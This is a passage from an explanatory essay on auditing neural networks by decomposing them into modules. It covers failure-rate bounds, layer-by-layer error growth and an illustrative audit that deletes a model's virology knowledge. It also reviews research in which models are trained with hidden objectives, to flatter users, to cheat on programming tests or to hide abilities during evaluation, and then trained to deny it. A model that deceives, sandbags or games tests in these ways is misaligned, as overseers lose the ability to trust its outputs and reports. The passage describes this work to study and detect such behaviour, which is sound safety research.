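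This method scales because it reruns a discovery algorithm without proving anything about the network's computation. Exact proofs are harder to scale. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that verifying networks with on-off neurons is NP-complete, so running time can grow exponentially with network size, and that there is a wide gap between the networks solvers can handle and those in real use. Dividing a network into modules could make each proof smaller, but the auditor then has to work out what the separate results allow in combination.

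### Adding up failure rates

If fifty modules each fail on at most one input in a thousand, the union bound says that at least one of them fails on at most $50\times 0.001$, or 5%, of inputs. The bound holds however the failures are related. Vin and colleagues use it to combine two contracts. If the contracts hold with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1+p_2-1$.

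| How the fifty modules' failures are related | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
| All fail on the same inputs | 0.1% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| Never two on the same input | 5.0% |

The bound is far too pessimistic only if the modules' failures coincide. They may well coincide in a network, since one strange input can disturb many modules, but the auditor would have to show that they do.

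To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% for a model with 50 modules using the union bound, each module may fail on at most one input in 50,000. If 50 independent results each have 95% confidence, the probability that all of them are correct is only about 8%, so 95% confidence in the combined result requires about 99.9% confidence in each. That takes roughly 345,000 tests per module without a failure, or 17 million in total, compared with about 3,000 for testing the whole model directly.

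Decomposition therefore gains little if the modules are only tested separately on random inputs. An auditor can do better by running the whole model and checking all fifty contracts on every run. If none fails in 3,000 runs, the 0.1% bound applies to all of them together, so the auditor doesn't need to add up separate rates. But this is still a test of the whole model on typical inputs, and its main advantage is that a failure shows which module caused it.

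Proofs bring larger savings. A proven contract adds nothing to the failure rate, and a proof that covers some inputs leaves only the others to test. In the drone study, proofs and stated assumptions covered 53% of the scenes, and the bound on failure fell from 0.39% to 0.19%. Redundancy also helps, because if the system fails only when two particular modules fail together, its failure rate cannot exceed the lower of their two rates.

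### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Some contracts promise an approximation instead of a yes-or-no result. Suppose the recovered description of each layer is wrong by at most 0.01, and each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most $g$. The total error after layer $n$ is then at most

$$e_n=g\,e_{n-1}+0.01,\qquad e_0=0.$$

| Growth per layer, $g$ | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
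|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 10.23 |

If each layer doubles the error it receives, the total is $0.01\times(2^{10}-1)=10.23$. If the safety claim requires a total error of at most 1, the ten descriptions can't establish it, even though each is accurate to 0.01. About half of the total comes from the first layer, whose error of 0.01 doubles nine times to 5.12, so describing early layers more accurately helps most.

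Such a bound overestimates the error when the errors cannot all reinforce one another. A layer may double an error in one direction but shrink it in most others, and errors from different layers may partly cancel. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in their small transformers. The combined matrix that determines attention is very close to rank one, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. But when they simplified each of the matrices that make it up and added the worst-case errors, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small.

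Measuring how errors actually grow can show whether a tighter proof is worth looking for, though a measurement is not itself a bound. An auditor has several ways to tighten the proof:

- Treat neighbouring modules as one. Gross and colleagues avoided the useless bound by simplifying the combined matrix instead of its factors. The cost is a larger module to verify.
- Keep track of shared inputs, as their correction for shared tokens does, so that separate worst cases cannot contradict each other.
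- Divide the inputs into smaller regions and calculate a bound for each. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a faster tool for these calculations proved stability properties of a network controlling a quadrotor that a slower tool left unresolved. But halving the range of each of $d$ inputs creates $2^d$ regions, which is hopeless for the hundreds of numbers in a residual stream.
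- Write contracts that stop errors from spreading. The infusion pump's limiter keeps the dose at 10 or below even if the request it receives is wrong by 50. An on-off pattern works similarly, because a small error doesn't matter as long as no neuron crosses zero.

### Properties that belong to no one module

Before proving anything about a module, the auditor has to write a contract that states what the module must do. This is feasible for a module that closes brackets. The contract could assume that the text contains an unclosed "<" and guarantee that the module raises the score of ">" by at least 2. A short program can check both conditions.

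"Does not deceive" is much harder to turn into contracts. A model might have one module that recalls facts, another that predicts what the reader will conclude, and a third that chooses the words. All three could do their jobs correctly while the model misleads someone. The model would also need the same modules to write fiction or explain a common misconception, so forbidding what any of them does would remove useful abilities without isolating the deception.

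A property that belongs to no single module can sometimes still be verified. Whether a patient ever gets an overdose depends on the patient's body and the time between doses as well as on the dosing network. Daggitt and colleagues could still derive a contract for the network because known equations connect each dose to the later concentration. The proof method of Gross and colleagues works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but deception in open conversation has no accepted one, so the auditor has no formula to start from.

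However, an auditor may not need a complete definition of deception, because many harmful actions can be described narrowly, such as sending a payment above a certain amount without approval. The auditor also doesn't need to explain every part of the model if the residue's effect has a known limit, as with the pump's unexplained code. Suppose the verified modules always score "refuse" at least 3 points above "comply" for a defined class of requests, and the residue can change the difference by at most 1. The model will then always score "refuse" higher for those requests, whatever the residue computes.

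The braking system shows that this approach works when engineers can add a suitable part. A small filter overrides the throttle controller whenever the car seems too close to the one ahead. Vin and colleagues proved that the filter brakes in that case, so they did not need a contract for the controller.

This is a good reason to aim for narrow claims, but it limits the role of recovered modules. A payment limit is easier to enforce with a filter outside the model, which doesn't require understanding the network. For harms that no filter can recognise, the auditor needs a worst-case bound on the residue inside the model, and current decompositions of language models, including VPD's, do not provide one.

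An auditor can also make narrow claims about deception by choosing a form of it that a program can check. For instance, the claim could be that the model never answers yes when a tool has returned an error and the user asks whether the tool worked. A proof of this would be valuable, but it would cover only that kind of lie.

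## Planning an audit around recovered modules

If an auditor recovers modules first and decides afterwards what they prove, almost any result can seem to support a safety claim. A sound procedure starts with the claim and fixes the tests before anyone sees the results:

1. State the safety claim, including the version of the model and the inputs it covers.
2. Write down the expected modules and connections, as for a reflexion model, and set pass and fail thresholds.
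3. Recover the structure with at least two methods that rely on different evidence.
4. Record where the results agree, where they contradict each other or the expected architecture, and what neither method explains.
5. Run the intervention tests at the module boundaries.
6. Decide which claims the results support, and drop the rest.

### An example: deleting knowledge of virology

Suppose a developer wants to offer the public a language model that lacks specialist knowledge of virology, while approved laboratories keep the full version. The developer believes that this knowledge is contained in one group of MLP neurons, module V, and plans to delete that module. The thresholds and results in this example are illustrative.

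The auditor's claim is that without V, the model does no better than guessing on specialist virology questions, even after brief retraining on related text, and works normally on other subjects. This is much narrower than the claim that the model can't help anyone make a dangerous virus, which would also depend on the model's general knowledge of biology and on information that users supply.

Next, the auditor writes down two neighbouring modules, B for general biology and Q for reading multiple-choice questions and picking a letter. Both should feed V, and deleting V should harm neither. The auditor also prepares 1,000 four-option virology questions. Guessing would score 25%, give or take 2.7 points at 95% confidence, so a pass mark of 30% allows for chance variation.

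One recovery method groups neurons by their influence on predictions and selects 400 for module V. The other trains a mask on virology questions and selects 500. The two sets share 300 neurons. Of the 200 that only the second method selected, 40 respond to answer letters in every subject, which contradicts the expected architecture. Deleting these 40 lowers accuracy in all subjects, so the auditor assigns them to module Q.

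The auditor tests all 560 neurons that at least one method assigned to V, because a missed neuron could leave some of the knowledge behind. The 300 neurons that both methods assigned to V would be a safer basis for explaining what V does. The residue includes every attention head, since neither method examined them.

The intact model answers 72% of the virology questions correctly. Results between the two thresholds are inconclusive.

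| Test | Pass | Fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology accuracy without V | At most 30% | Over 35% | 28%, pass |
| Same, with reworded and translated questions | At most 30% | Over 35% | 33%, inconclusive |
| Virology accuracy without 560 random neurons from the same layers | At least 70% | Under 65% | 71%, pass |
| Largest fall in any other subject without V | At most 3 points | Over 6 points | 2 points, pass |
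| Virology accuracy without V, after retraining | At most 35% | Over 40% | 51%, fail |

In the last test, the auditor retrains the model on text about half of the viruses and asks only about the other half. Some improvement is likely because viruses share features, so the thresholds are looser. But a score of 51% suggests that the remaining weights still contained much of the missing knowledge.

The claim requires a pass on every test except the random control, which checks that the method is selective. Good results on other tests therefore can't make up for this failure. The auditor can report that deleting V suppresses direct answers, but not that V contains all of the model's virology knowledge. If the public can't retrain the model, a weaker claim without the retraining clause might be enough. The auditor would then have to settle the inconclusive result with new questions, especially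 if the developer enlarges V in response to the old ones.

Real models fail in the same way. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a standard unlearning method to suppress a trained small model's knowledge of biology. Just 50 steps of retraining restored the model's original performance on biology text.

### How much accuracy each use needs

A module that fails a strict test may still be accurate enough for another use. The table lists five uses, ordered by how accurate the modules must be.

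| Use | What has to be right | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Directing attention | Modules point to problems more often than chance | Wasted time, if the auditor also looks elsewhere |
| Explaining a failure | The named parts caused this failure | A repair that doesn't work |
| Checking that an edit stayed local | The boundaries, and the measured effects across them | An unnoticed side effect |
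| Re-testing only changed modules | A complete list of connections, and a contract for each module | A new fault in a module nobody re-tested |
| Certifying modules separately | All five conditions for a component-wise argument | A false safety claim |

One good way to test an explanation is to use it to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied how a small model trained on Python code determines whether to close a nested list with two brackets. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail, which it did. Long lists also caused ordinary models of similar ability to fail.

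An auditor can check an edit for side effects by comparing the activity of every other module before and after the edit, on the same inputs. The modules' labels don't have to be correct for this, but the inputs must include the cases where a side effect would be harmful.

Re-testing only the changed modules is much more demanding. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the developer first has to freeze the modules that should stay the same. The frozen modules still receive different inputs, so their old test results apply only if the changed module keeps its contract.

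If a developer certifies a module separately, its test results may overstate the performance of the full model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They retrained 32 of the model's 128 experts as a separate model and then put them back. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts had done by themselves.

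### Does access to internals help auditors?

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. The experiment shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributed.

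AuditBench makes such comparisons repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

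With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which automatically generated many text fragments for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results:

- On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
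- On models trained with conversations and the same training against confession, success stayed at about 34%.
- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

Internal evidence sometimes made a large difference. In chat-only runs on one model, the agent found the model's scepticism towards laws regulating AI in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features, it succeeded in 8. Features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. But two of the prompt-generating tools did better, with 15 successes each.

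Finding relevant evidence was often not enough. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Current agents are much stronger and might make better use of the same evidence.

Human auditors also had trouble in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and a second team had to identify those models. To win, the second team had to assign at least a 90% probability of hiding abilities to every model that was doing so and at most 50% to every honest one, with understandable evidence for each accusation. It classified one model correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80 hours in which it could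 also retrain the models.

Probes, simple classifiers that read activations, correctly indicated deception in one model. They also raised false alarms about honest models that the opposing team had trained to behave oddly, for instance by overusing double negatives. Retraining was more informative because a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that was hiding its abilities, though it sometimes improved honest models too.

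Success rates also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 test models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a model into token predictions, became more helpful for finding the planted rule the more a model's abilities improved. A damaged test model can therefore make a useful tool look weak. But narrow training can also leave obvious traces that make a behaviour unrealistically easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says that nobody knows whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

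An auditor can still use planted behaviours to check a procedure, by planting one in a copy of the model and asking a colleague to find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest mixing the copy's weights with the original ones,

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{original}+q\,W_{trained},$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. The auditor can then choose a value at which the copy shows the behaviour but otherwise resembles the original model.

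Internal evidence can also make an audit report look better supported than it is. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports on 60 cases. Reports cited an average of 3.9 pieces of evidence when auditors saw only a model's outward behaviour, 10.1 when they saw internal evidence, and 9.7 when that internal evidence was shuffled. Part of the increase arose because the internal packages contained about six times as many items. Still, the amount of internal evidence a report cites is a poor measure of the audit's quality. Auditors can check whether their conclusions depend on the recovered modules by repeating the analysis with shuffled module labels.

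These experiments tested features, probes and steering rather than recovered modules. They support using internal evidence to choose what to investigate, alongside systematic prompting. None of them required auditors to show that a model was safe.

### Building modules in during training

A developer can choose a model's modules before training it. Modularizing-while-Training does this for the classes of an image classifier. Other methods create modules for skills or subjects, or make the connections between parts easier to follow.

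The reinforcement-learning method in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* gives every neuron a position and penalises long connections. In small networks that steer an agent around a grid, separate modules formed for different directions of movement. Disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%, but the agent could still use the other module.

A faulty module did more damage than a disabled one. In a three-dimensional version of the task, disabling a module lowered the success rate by an average of 36%, while reversing the signs of its weights lowered it by 73%. An ablation test therefore doesn't measure how much harm a malfunctioning module can do. The researchers suggest that developers could verify such modules in isolation, but they did not try this.

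Gradient routing assigns data to modules directly. During training, each example produces a gradient that indicates how to adjust each weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block parts of this gradient so that chosen data mainly change a chosen part of the network. What the network learns from related data tends to end up in the same part, an effect they call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

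Absorption matters because nobody can label all the dangerous text in a large collection. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with some neurons and an attention head set aside for Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parts, the remaining model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

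The method was also applied to biology articles in Wikipedia. After deletion, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, seven times as many as the model that had unlearned it after training. A model trained without articles on biology or related subjects needed the same number of steps as the model after deletion. Module V would have needed a similar match to pass its retraining test.

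In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module for each subject to every layer. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing modules gave results close to those of separate models trained without the corresponding data, and GRAM used about a fifth of the training compute.

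An auditor shouldn't expect a model to score zero on a subject after losing the module for it. In a test with children's stories, a model without the module for one topic predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. For a model never trained on the topic, the figure was 65%. General knowledge of language accounts for much of this performance, so the right comparison is with a model that wasn't trained on the data.

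GRAM comes closest to providing the boundary that a component-wise argument needs, because a removed module cannot affect the output. But when the module is switched on, its output enters the shared residual stream without any limit. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would erode the separation. They note that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one that overlaps with it.

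EMO, the mixture-of-experts model, needs no subject labels. During training, all the tokens in a document must use the same limited pool of experts, so groups of experts specialise in subjects such as health or politics. Keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowers accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose disabling groups of experts to remove unwanted abilities, but they have not tested whether those abilities would remain elsewhere in the model.

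Other methods act on the connections. Filan and colleagues trained small networks to make their clusters more separate, with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, did something similar and obtained smaller, non-overlapping circuits. But Roland and colleagues report that this training did not make the clusters more specialised in particular tasks.

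Gao and colleagues go further and force most weights to be exactly zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. At the same level of performance, the circuits for simple tasks have about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. One circuit, which closes a string with the right type of quotation mark, has nine connections. Its four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough to inspect by hand.

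*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, unlike those of ordinary models. But a single weight can belong to several circuits, so sparsity alone doesn't create separate modules.

| Method | Largest model | Cost | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on long connections | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons | Success rate 0.8 to 12.5% lower, training 17% longer | That developers can verify the modules separately |
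| Routing biology to its own parts | 254 million parameters | 5 to 6% more compute | That deletion removes dangerous skills in large models |
| GRAM | 5 billion parameters | Up to 10% more active MLP parameters | That the separation survives later training |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters | Up to 1.9 points on broad tests | That disabling experts removes an ability |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | That circuits for complex behaviour stay readable |

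None of these methods proves that active modules don't interfere with each other, so an auditor still needs the boundary tests. With these methods, though, the auditor knows in advance which parts to test.

### Rewriting instead of documenting

Retraining a model to have modules, instead of recovering its existing structure, lets engineers choose the boundaries, but it can lose undocumented behaviour that people relied on. It also produces a new model, so evidence about the old one no longer applies.

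The cost of a modular design is easier to justify for language models than for conventional software because developers replace models often. A government agency may run the same program for decades and has to justify the full cost of a rewrite, whereas an AI developer will probably train a successor anyway and would pay only the extra cost of training it with modules. For GRAM, that extra cost seems small enough to justify a trial on a larger model, but weight-sparse training is far too expensive for a leading model.

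For a model already in use, one option between documenting it and rewriting it resembles refactoring, in which programmers reorganise existing code. Wang, Bhagia and Min took an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and continued its training with the shared-pool rule. The model then showed signs of modularity, though weaker ones than a model trained with the rule from the start.

An auditor could also build a readable copy of one important part of the model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest saving compute by training such copies on narrow subjects such as deception. The auditor could use the copy to form hypotheses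 but would have to test each one on the original model, because the two models may reach the same answer in different ways.
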